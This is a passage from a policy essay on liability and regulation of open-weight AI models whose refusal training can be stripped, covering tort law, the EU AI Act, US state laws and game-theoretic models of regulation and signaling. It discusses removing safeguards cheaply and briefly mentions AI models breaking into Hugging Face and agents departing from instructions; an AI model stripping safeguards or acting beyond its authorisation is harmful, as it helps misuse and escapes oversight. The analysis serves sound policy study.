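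License terms can't substitute for an exemption either. Apache 2.0, the license for gpt-oss, disclaims warranties and limits liability toward people who accept it. That could defeat a claim by a company that built a product on the model and lost money when it failed, but the patient never accepted the license. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, the duty of care doesn't come from a contract, so an agreement between the developer and the person who downloaded the model can't waive her rights.

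A usage policy that forbids attacks may help the developer show that it warned people. It might also let the developer recover its losses from someone who broke the terms, though an anonymous hobbyist is rarely worth suing. But the more precisely a policy describes a forbidden use, the harder it is for the developer to claim later that it didn't foresee that use.

### Treating the model as a defective product

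The family might also claim that the model was a defective product. One federal court has held that a chatbot built on a language model is a product, but the law in most states is unsettled. American product liability law covers only commercial sale or distribution. Ramakrishnan thinks it almost certainly doesn't cover a release without a commercial motive. The law arguably applies when a company gives away a model to increase demand for something it sells.

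Under one test for defective design, the jury weighs the product's benefits against its risks. Under California's instruction, jurors consider whether a safer alternative was feasible and what it would have cost. Once the plaintiff has shown that the design contributed to the harm, the defendant must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. The parties would again argue about durable safeguards, but the developer would bear the burden of proof.

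Older cases about machinery resemble the removal of a model's safeguards more closely than any AI case decided so far. One of them, *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), strongly favors developers of open-weight models. An employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-molding machine, and the machine injured a worker's hand. New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer. It held that a manufacturer need not design safety features that nobody can circumvent, and that it did not matter whether the manufacturer could have foreseen a deliberate bypass.

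The same court later limited the rule. In 1986 it let a claim go ahead over a forklift with a removable overhead guard, because a manufacturer may be liable if it deliberately made a product to work without its safety feature. In 1998, in a meat grinder case, it held that a manufacturer might have to warn users about the danger of removing a guard. Developers publish weights so that people can change them, which makes a model look more like the forklift than the molding machine. Developers would be worse off in other states, which put more emphasis on whether the manufacturer could foresee the alteration.

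### Developers that cannot pay

Liability deters a developer only up to the value of what it owns, even if it is certain to lose in court. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. Taking care saves such a defendant more under negligence, where enough care avoids liability entirely, than under strict liability, where the defendant still pays whenever harm occurs.

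The durable safeguard from the Hand example shows the difference. Suppose the developer's assets, *A*, are less than the $500 million loss. Under strict liability, the developer expects to lose 1% of *A* without the safeguard, and $2 million plus 0.2% of *A* with it, so installing it saves money only if *A* is more than $250 million. Under negligence, the developer can either expect to lose 1% of *A* or spend $2 million to escape liability, so installing it saves money once *A* is more than $200 million. The safeguard is worth its cost to society whatever the developer owns, but a start-up with $50 million would spend $2 million to avoid an expected loss of at most $500,000.

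MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, disputes Shavell's ranking. He finds that strict liability produces more care when precautions require money, as safeguards do, rather than just effort. In this example, a developer can't lose in a lawsuit the money it has already spent on the safeguard, but that lowers the threshold under strict liability only to about $249.5 million. Negligence still does better, though the ranking might change for developers that can choose any level of spending instead of one of two options.

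On the same figures, refusal training can be worth buying for legal cover even when it isn't worth buying for protection. If a developer with at least $500 million were certain to be held liable for any harm, its expected cost would be $5 million. Refusal training that costs $200,000 would then pay for itself if it lowered the chance of losing the case by about four percentage points, even though it prevents only $100,000 of expected harm. The start-up with $50 million would need a reduction of 40 points. If refusal training is largely for legal cover, rich developers should invest more in it than poor ones, even when their models are equally capable.

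No developer could pay the full damages from the largest disasters. Ramakrishnan describes a company with $5 billion that could cut the risk of a $200 billion catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.1% by spending another $150 million. That would prevent $800 million of expected harm, but under strict liability it would save the company only about $20 million in expected damages. A negligence rule gives the company a stronger reason to act, since the extra care could free it from liability altogether, and an in-house lawyer can make that case to its managers.

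In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil favors strict liability for advanced AI, comparing the technology to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Under that rule, developers could not use a removable safeguard as a defense, so it would help them only by preventing harm. Ramakrishnan objects that developers would be liable for every misuse of a useful ability. The developer of a model that teaches programming very well could be liable when one student robs a cryptocurrency wallet. Courts have also generally refused to apply this kind of strict liability to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them.

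Compulsory insurance is another possible remedy. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) finds that it tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful their customers are and weakens care when they can't. Safeguards on open weights are unusually easy to observe, because an insurer can try to remove them before setting the premium. But such requirements may shut out developers with few assets, including academic groups whose models pose little danger.

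### European rules from December 9, 2026

In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) makes the product claim much more important because it treats software, including AI systems, as a product and does not require claimants to prove that the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, so models released earlier will probably remain under the older rules. The patient's family could claim for her death, but the hospital could not claim for its own losses because the directive does not compensate companies.

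The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research should qualify. A company that releases weights to win customers for its paid services may not, and a model with a license as restrictive as Llama's may not count as open source. Courts have not yet decided whether most open-weight releases qualify. If the exemption doesn't apply, the directive doesn't let manufacturers use license terms or other contracts to exclude their liability to injured people.

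Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking account of its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the preamble, this use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. An extortion gang's attack looks very different. But the family could rely on another provision, under which a manufacturer's liability for a defective product is not reduced because a third party's act also contributed to the harm. The preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a weakness in a product's cybersecurity. The family would argue that refusals anyone can remove in minutes are a similar weakness.

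The developer would answer that the hobbyist created the defect. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available on the market counts as a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that this rule covers companies that substantially modify general-purpose AI models. It would probably not cover the hobbyist, because supply "on the market" means supply in the course of a commercial activity. A firm such as Abliteration, which sells a version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed, would be a more likely defendant if it served European customers.

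Hacker and Holweg suggest dividing responsibility by keeping the original model and testing it. If it behaves properly under standard conditions, the fault most likely lies with whoever changed it. This test would make refusal training very valuable to a developer, because the intact model would refuse the gang's request and the stripped one would comply. But it would also attribute part of the harm to the wrong party. The stripped model can plan an attack because of what the developer taught it, and the test measures only whether the original complies, not where that ability came from. A fairer test would compare the stripped model with one that never acquired the ability. If the gang could have done as much damage with that model, the developer's share of the blame is small.

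## What regulators require and how developers respond

Courts usually examine a safeguard after someone has suffered harm, but regulators can set conditions before a developer publishes the weights. Whether a removable safeguard meets those conditions depends mostly on which versions of the model the rule covers. Refusal training may be enough for a rule that covers only the model as released, but it does very little to meet one that also covers versions people could make by modifying it. As of December 2026, few binding rules cover modified versions.

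| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Is refusal training enough? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ordinary models | In force | Yes, though the developer's duties require no safeguard at all |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | In force | Only if the risk stays acceptable after removal |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Yes, if the developer describes it honestly |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Yes, on the same condition |
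| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Probably not, for a dangerous model |
| Federal bills | Pending | Depends on which version evaluators test |
| China's rules for public services | In force | Yes, if the service passes refusal tests |

### The European Union

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements if they publish the weights and basic information about the model's design and use. None of these requirements involves safeguards, so a developer could publish a small model that refuses no requests and still comply.

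Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, note that the Act denies the exemption to open-source products that earn money. The exemption also ends once a model poses "systemic risk," which the Act presumes of any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. An H100 processor performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, so the 2.1 million processor-hours used to train gpt-oss-120b amount to at most about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The model is therefore probably just under the threshold, although the Commission can also designate models below it as posing systemic risk.

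Developers of systemic-risk models must test them adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, whether or not they publish the weights. A voluntary Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, explains how to comply. Its safety chapter calls for mitigations that withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, so refusal training that a free program can remove in ten minutes does not qualify. The chapter also requires developers to take account of how they release the model.

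A developer could still comply with nothing stronger than refusal training if it showed that the model's risks were acceptable without that training. The assessment of the unguarded model would then satisfy the regulator, and the refusals would add little. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the Code acknowledges that misuse of open weights is hard to monitor, so it emphasizes safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on a model.

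Mistral AI, which publishes weights, signed the Code along with OpenAI, Google and others, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The Act can also treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the test as whether the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough measure, Commission guidelines ask whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For gpt-oss-120b, that would be about 700,000 processor-hours, more than 300 times what Anthropic needed to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. Removing a model's refusals may well change its systemic risk,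 but it will almost never take enough computing power to reach the Commission's threshold.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order a developer to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that the office can order a developer to take a model off the market. For an open-weight model, such an order would stop the developer from distributing it but would not remove copies already downloaded.

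The AI Office has moved cautiously so far. The European Commission says the office's first choice is to hold technical discussions with developers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit has 36 staff. A unit that size could probably strip the safeguards from a few important models a year and test them, but could not do this for every release.

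The office also depends on what developers tell it. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. No published decision yet shows how robust a safeguard on open weights must be.

Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has also prohibited AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. An image model stripped of its safeguards could fall under that ban. It is less clear whether the original developer would be responsible, or only the person who supplied the stripped version.

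### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the European threshold. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and must follow it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments before releasing a new model. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

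The law applies to open releases because its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify. But it lets each developer choose its own safeguards. A developer could write that it relies on refusal training, that users can remove that training, and that it accepts the remaining risk, and it would comply as long as it did what it described. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which would probably prevent a developer from presenting ordinary refusal training as protection against determined attackers.

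SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. For cyberattacks, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. The law may therefore not cover an extortion gang that directs a model stripped of its safeguards through each step of an attack, however much damage the attack does.

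New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A regulator applying that rule would almost certainly have had to consider how easily people remove refusals. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the bill close to California's SB 53. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Refusal training will satisfy the law on roughly the same terms as in California.

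An earlier California bill, SB 1047, addressed modified copies much more directly. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, and their "derivatives." A fine-tuned copy remained a derivative unless the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The 2,200 processor-hours that Anthropic used on GLM-5.3 would come to less than a thousandth of that computing threshold, so in practice every copy stripped of its safeguards would have remained the original developer's responsibility.

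SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent a model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties or an attack on infrastructure causing $500 million in damage. If a model could enable such harm once its refusals were removed, its developer would have struggled to show that refusals alone were reasonable care. However, the bill's shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, which excluded copies others had downloaded after publication.

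Supporters of open weights objected that a developer can't foresee or prevent everything that strangers do to its model. The bill partly addressed this objection by requiring reasonable care, not a guarantee. But no one could say what reasonable care meant when the available durable safeguards were unreliable, and a cautious developer might have stopped publishing weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it singled out large, expensive models regardless of where people used them.

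### Federal bills and China

The United States has no federal law that requires safeguards on open weights. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress as of early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Refusal training would help the developer win approval if evaluators tested the model as submitted, but hardly at all if they removed that training first. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards for safeguards to meet. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That wording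 fits an agent that departs from its instructions better than a model that follows a criminal's instructions after its safeguards have been removed.

China's binding rules mostly concern services that companies offer to the public. The 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI apply to open and closed models alike, but Özcan and colleagues describe them as focused on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. In 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a compliance test. Under it, a service should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, mostly about political content and discrimination, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer.

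Chinese regulators measure refusals, which gives a Chinese developer that runs its own chatbot a strong reason to train its model to refuse. The published weights may inherit that training. But the test applies to the service, so it doesn't show how a copy behaves when someone has removed its refusals and runs it at home.

TC260's separate AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2026, deals with open models more directly. According to Tse and colleagues, it calls on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses. A developer could do all of this with a removable safeguard and a well-written license. Stricter rules may follow, since China's economic planning agency said in November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*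 (2026).

### A voluntary framework that tests the stripped model

The clearest demand for durable safeguards comes from the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which has no legal force. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, published the framework in November 2026. In it, Tse and colleagues argue that developers should assess an open-weight model by what a well-resourced team could get out of it rather than by how the released version behaves. They call testing after adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release."

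The framework also includes resistance to modification in that worst-case test. A developer should try every kind of change someone could make to the weights, including further training, direct editing and merging the model with another. Tse and colleagues concede that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across this range, which makes estimates of the remaining risk more uncertain for open weights than for a model behind an API. They want developers to report that uncertainty.

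The results place a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable for the original model and for modified versions, including uncensored ones, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as staged release or access for vetted researchers. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. Filtering dangerous material from the training data could move a model from yellow to green, but refusal training can't, because the test assumes that someone has removed it.

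The zones are less strict than they appear, because a staged release normally ends with the developer publishing the weights. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, but copies with the safeguards removed appeared within days.

Under the framework, developers should also consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. If a model only repeats abilities that are cheap and easy to find elsewhere, Tse and colleagues consider the added risk minimal. This is sensible for one release, but several equally capable developers can each cite the others' models as a reason to publish their own. Tse and colleagues recognize that small increases can add up over successive releases, and recommend that developers periodically review the total. But no outside body assigns models to zones, so each developer makes that judgment about its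 own product.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

A safety rule that applies to the wrong company can make a product less safe, even if companies obey it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a game between a developer, which builds a general-purpose model, and an adapter, which tailors it to a particular use. A regulator first sets a minimum safety level for one or both companies, which then agree how to split the revenue. The developer brings the model to safety level β₀, and the adapter raises it to a final level β₁. Either company can walk away, leaving both with nothing.

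In the simplest version, safety is the only thing the companies choose, and their payoffs are:

Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Adapter: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of final safety, δ is the developer's share, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ determine how expensive safety is for each company. Because the cost terms are squared, each additional unit of safety costs more than the last.

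Suppose *r* is 1, the companies split the revenue equally, and both cost coefficients are 0.25. The adapter adds safety until a little more would cost it as much as it would bring in, which happens at 1 unit. The developer makes the same calculation and also adds 1 unit. Final safety is 2, and each company earns 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 1², or 0.75.

Now suppose the regulator requires the adapter, but not the developer, to reach a safety level of at least 1.6, which is below the product's current level of 2. The developer knows that the adapter must reach 1.6 even if it starts from zero. An adapter that supplies all the safety itself still earns 0.5 × 1.6 − 0.25 × 1.6², or 0.16, which is better than dropping out. If the developer supplies no safety, it spends nothing and earns 0.5 × 1.6, or 0.80, which is more than the 0.75 it earned before. It therefore supplies none, and final safety falls from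 2 to 1.6.

| Minimum safety level | Developer supplies | Adapter adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Adapter earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.6 for the adapter | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 3 for the adapter | 0.55 | 2.45 | 3 | 1.42 | 0 |
| 2 for the developer, 4 for the adapter | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With these figures, any floor between 1.5 and 2 backfires. Under a lower floor, the developer would lose too much revenue by supplying nothing, so it behaves as before. A floor above 2 raises safety, but at 3 the developer leaves the adapter with no profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor below the unregulated level will backfire in any game of this form in which the companies share revenue. They also find the effect in simulations where the companies invest in performance as well as safety.

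Both companies do better when the regulator sets suitable floors for each. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and each company earns 1.00 instead of 0.75. Each company's work raises the other's revenue, but neither considers that when acting alone or can trust the other's promise to do more. Regulation makes that promise binding, and Laufer and colleagues suggest this might help explain why some companies ask for it.

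From December 2027, the EU will come close to regulating adapters alone for smaller open-source models. Companies that supply high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, will have safety duties, while the developer of the underlying model will have almost none. This would probably backfire only slightly, because many developers give their weights away and so receive little of the adapter's revenue. If the developer in the example received a tenth of the revenue instead of half, it would supply only 0.2 units of safety without regulation. Only floors between 1.9 and 2 would then backfire, and safety would fall by at most 5%.

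### What cheap removal would change

The model's main limit for open weights is its assumption that adapters can add safety but never remove it, so the final level β₁ can't be lower than the developer's β₀. It also assumes that greater safety brings in more revenue and that everyone obeys the safety floor. But people can earn money by selling abliterated AI models, which refuse less, and an anonymous hobbyist who uploads a copy without safeguards can ignore the floor.

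Laufer and colleagues do not analyze the removal of safeguards, so this extends their example and is not one of their results. The floor of 1.6 on adapters still applies, but some people now download the weights and run the model directly. Before the rule, a casual user among them had the 1 unit of safety that the developer supplied. After it, this user has none, because the developer leaves safety to adapters, whose products the user never touches. A determined user removes the safeguards and has zero safety either way. The weak rule therefore does more damage than the original model shows, and all the additional damage falls on people whom a removable safeguard could have protected.

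A safety floor for the developer avoids this problem, but its effect depends on when the regulator measures safety. Suppose the floors are 2 for the developer and 4 for the adapter, and durable safety costs the developer four times as much as removable safety. The developer's share of the revenue is 2, so it makes a profit of 1 if it meets its floor with a removable safeguard, which costs 1, and loses 2 if it uses a durable one, which costs 4.

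If a regulator tests only the intact model, the developer will use a removable safeguard, and anyone who strips it will reduce the model's safety to zero. If the regulator tests the model after trying to strip the safeguard, the developer in this example won't publish the weights. It would publish them only if durable safety cost no more than twice as much as removable safety. Strict testing can thus protect the public by preventing a release as well as by improving it, but preventing a release also denies the public the benefits of open weights. Research that makes durable safeguards cheaper would ease this tradeoff, which a higher minimum safety requirement could not do.

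### Rules that reward openness

Governments also influence whether developers publish weights. Qiu and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the backfiring model, treat openness as a scale from 0 (not released) to 1 (fully open). The regulator sets a threshold θ, and a developer whose model falls below it incurs a cost *p*, such as the paperwork from which the AI Act exempts open-source models. The developer chooses how open to make the model, and an adapter then decides how much to improve it.

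Opening the model up to the threshold is worthwhile for the developer, compared with keeping it closed, only if:

p > θ × [α₀ + (δ − ε − c)α₁]

Here α₀ is the model's original performance and α₁ is its performance after adaptation. δ is the developer's share of revenue from a closed model, ε is the reputation the developer gains from openness, and *c* is the cost of running the model, which users pay when the model is open. The bracketed term is what the developer gives up by opening the model fully. This loss grows with the model's capability, so a fixed exemption persuades developers of weak models more easily than developers of strong ones.

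For a weak model, a well-chosen rule can leave both companies better off, because the adapter can make improvements that the developer would not have made. For a strong model, the rule at best moves money from the developer to the adapter. If the threshold is too high relative to the cost *p*, the developer keeps its model closed and pays *p*, which leaves both companies worse off and the model no more open. If the threshold and *p* are both very high, the developer releases nothing.

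Neither the threshold nor the cost in this model depends on safeguards. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator would also have to consider safety risks. If it ignores them, an exemption for openness encourages developers to publish weights but gives them no reason to make those weights safer. The AI Act limits this danger by excluding models with systemic risk from its exemption. Open and closed developers of those models have similar duties, but only closed developers can meet some of them by monitoring users. The law may therefore encourage developers of the most capable models to keep them closed.

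A developer can also withdraw from part of a market. The license for Meta's Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, grants no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. Meta had earlier blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation for a similar decision. Like other license terms, this one deters law-abiding companies much more than criminals.

### Proposals for regulating adapters

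If developers can't control what happens to their weights, regulators could place duties on the people who modify them. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) compare this with making the original developer responsible for limiting risky modifications, and with relying on voluntary guidance and existing liability law. They would start with guidance and duties on the original developer, then add duties on those who modify the weights if the first measures proved insufficient.

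The order makes sense for closed models, whose developers control access. Williams and colleagues concede that many such duties would be impractical for open models. They also point out that if the law regulates only the original developer, that company could set up a subsidiary to make the modifications it can't legally make itself.

Their proposal for adapters would apply only to someone who modifies a model that the law already regulates. That person must also have knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards, or have had another reason to believe that the modification created an unacceptable risk. They would have to register with the authorities, explain what they had changed and why, and show either that the risk remained acceptable or that they had added other protections, such as confining the model to a restricted environment.

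Unlike the EU's test based on computing power, this one would cover someone who removes a model's safeguards in ten minutes. It would generally spare a company that unintentionally weakened a model's refusals while training it on harmless data, unless the company had reason to suspect a serious risk. Williams and colleagues also suggest exempting models whose original developer has shown that they can't pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards. This would give developers a commercial reason to do worst-case testing, because customers could more easily adapt a model that passed.

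Registration would also burden people who have good reasons to remove refusals. A security team investigating an attack on its own company might have to file paperwork before it could use a model to analyze the evidence without refusals. Small companies might give up on such models or ignore the rule. Williams and colleagues worry about both outcomes, and in 2025 they found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models. They therefore recommend that governments investigate whether modified models are involved in incidents before imposing such duties.

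Registration would be hardest to enforce against anonymous uploaders, and a single unregistered copy from one of them is enough to supply everyone else. Regulators could find a company such as Abliteration, which has customers and a public address, but they would have much more trouble finding a hobbyist who posts a model with its safeguards removed under a false name. Hosts could ask uploaders for proof of registration, but they would first have to recognize which uploads are modified versions of a regulated model. Tse and colleagues note that even the original developer's restrictions on use often disappear when someone uploads a modified version.

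## When a safeguard tells regulators something about the developer

Regulators learn much of what they know about a model from its developer. They can test only a few models themselves, so they have to judge which other developers are careful without testing their models. A safeguard can help them judge this even if it never stops anyone from misusing the model, as long as careless developers would not have installed it too. Refusal training doesn't help regulators identify careful developers because any developer can afford it.

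### A careful and a careless developer

The usual starting point is the hiring model in Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which an employer can't tell productive applicants from unproductive ones. In Spence's example, a productive worker is worth 2 to the employer and an unproductive one is worth 1. Schooling doesn't make anyone more productive, but each unit costs an unproductive worker 1 and a productive worker 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with a required amount of schooling and 1 to everyone else. If the requirement is between 1 and 2 units, only productive workers find it worth meeting, and the employer is right to pay them more.

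A regulator who can't see how careful a developer is has a similar problem. Let *R* be what a developer gains if others think it careful rather than careless, such as lighter supervision or a government contract. A safeguard costs a careful developer *C* and a careless one *K*. It separates the two when:

C ≤ R ≤ K

Suppose, using invented figures, that *R* is 10. Refusal training costs either developer 1, so both install it and the regulator learns nothing. Another measure costs the careful developer 6 and the careless one 14. The careful developer gains 4 by adopting it, but the careless one would lose 4 and doesn't adopt it, so the regulator can tell them apart.

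High cost alone would not have distinguished the two developers. If the measure cost both developers 9, both would adopt it, and if it cost both 11, neither would. The reward also has to stay within limits. If a government made large contracts depend on the measure and *R* rose to 15, the careless developer would pay 14 to adopt it too, and the regulator could no longer tell the two apart.

A careless developer might expect an outside test to cost more because its models are more likely to fail. Suppose a developer pays 2.8 for the test and loses another 16 in repairs, delay and bad publicity if its model fails. If a careful developer's models fail 20% of the time, it expects to pay 2.8 + 0.2 × 16, or 6. If a careless developer's models fail 70% of the time, it expects to pay 2.8 + 0.7 × 16, or 14. Costs also depend on preparation, since a developer that filtered its training data from the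 start has little left to do when a regulator asks about filtering, while one that didn't may have to retrain the model.

Spence also showed that signaling can waste money. Raising the schooling requirement from 1.1 units to 1.9 doesn't sort workers any better but costs the productive ones more. If two measures distinguish between developers equally well, a regulator should prefer the cheaper one, or one that also protects people.

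### What a passed test is worth

Real tests separate developers less cleanly, because careful developers sometimes fail and careless ones sometimes pass. Suppose every developer has to take a test, and the regulator starts out thinking that a developer is as likely to be careful as careless. If careful developers pass with probability *a* and careless ones with probability *b*, the chance that a developer that passed is careful is:

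a/(a + b)

The table compares two tests, again with invented pass rates.

| What the tester examines | Careful developers that pass | Careless developers that pass | Chance a developer is careful after a pass | Chance after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model as released | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| The model after modification | 80% | 30% | 73% | 22% |

Passing the test of the released model barely changes the regulator's belief about the developer, because almost every developer passes. Even if repeated results were independent, a developer would have to pass it about 18 times to provide as much evidence as passing the other test once.

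Governments do run the less informative kind of test. In July 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant than other Chinese open-weight models to prompts designed to bypass safeguards. It added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards. The finding is useful to a company choosing a model for its website, but it is weak evidence of how much Z.ai worries about misuse.

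A regulator learns little from a test after modification if the attack is weak. If the tester tries a single attack that the safeguards of 95% of careful developers and 85% of careless ones survive, a pass raises the regulator's belief that the developer is careful from 50% to just 53%. Qi and colleagues found that published claims about durable safeguards have often rested on attacks that were too weak. A developer that runs the test itself, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, also chooses the attacks and decides what to publish, so outsiders learn less from a good result than from an independent tester's.

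### Words, promises and model cards

Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that take no money or effort to send and that nobody can check. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed that such messages can carry information, but only in coarse categories, and that they carry more when the sender and receiver want similar things.

For example, suppose a model's danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The regulator wants restrictions that match the danger, while the developer wants them 0.1 lower. Each side's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the gap between the actual restrictions and the ones it wants. If the regulator believed exact figures, the developer would understate them, so they aren't credible. The developer can credibly convey at most whether the danger is above or below 0.7. The regulator then sets restrictions at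 0.35 for "below" and 0.85 for "above." A developer whose model is at 0.7 wants 0.6, which is halfway between, so it has no reason to prefer either answer. If the developer wanted restrictions at least 0.25 lower than the regulator did, the regulator could learn nothing from its statements.

Promises about safety are slightly credible because breaking them can damage a company's reputation, but the damage seems to be small. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories, one of which was Z.ai. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research on earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies were most likely to keep those on marking AI-generated content and least likely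 to keep those on securing model weights. Companies that cared mainly about appearances would behave this way, since outsiders can see a watermark but not a company's internal security, though watermarking may also be easier than securing weights.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) asks how to distinguish a developer that means its ethical principles from one that publishes the same principles to please customers and regulators. It compares the problem to mimicry among frogs. Poisonous frogs have bright colors that warn predators away, and harmless frogs with the same colors get the same protection. Predators have less reason to avoid bright frogs as the harmless ones become more common.

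Some claims in a model card are cheap talk, but outsiders can check others. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but not lie. Publishing the weights lets outsiders check more of the card. According to Vonk, when Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on building exploits for known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, could not have prevented a competitor from making that comparison. But the check came after the release, and nobody can tell from the weights which tests a developer skipped. Laws against false statements, such as California's, also make it riskier to lie in a model card.

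A long and detailed card used to be some evidence of effort. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview ran to 244 pages, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. AI makes such documents cheaper to produce. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) explains that a document separates good senders from bad ones only if producing it would cost a bad sender at least as much as the sender would gain. When AI help is cheap enough, bad senders use it while good ones may keep working by hand, and both can end up sending the same document. Suppose the reward for publishing a convincing safety report is 10. A careless developer would not publish one at a cost of 14, but would if AI cut the cost to 8.

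### When the developer pays

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023), in *Decoding Intentions*, a policy study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, looked for ways to make intentions about AI believable. They define a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender pays a price if it backs down. This differs from Spence's model, in which the price comes due whether or not anyone breaks a promise. They distinguish four mechanisms, which go back to Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021). Applied to open weights, they might look like this:

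| Mechanism | When the developer pays | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public promise not to release weights that fail a stated test |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Hiring outsiders to attack the model before release |
| Installment costs | Repeatedly after the start | Testing stripped copies every few months and publishing the results |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with some of it recoverable | A data-filtering system that later models can reuse |

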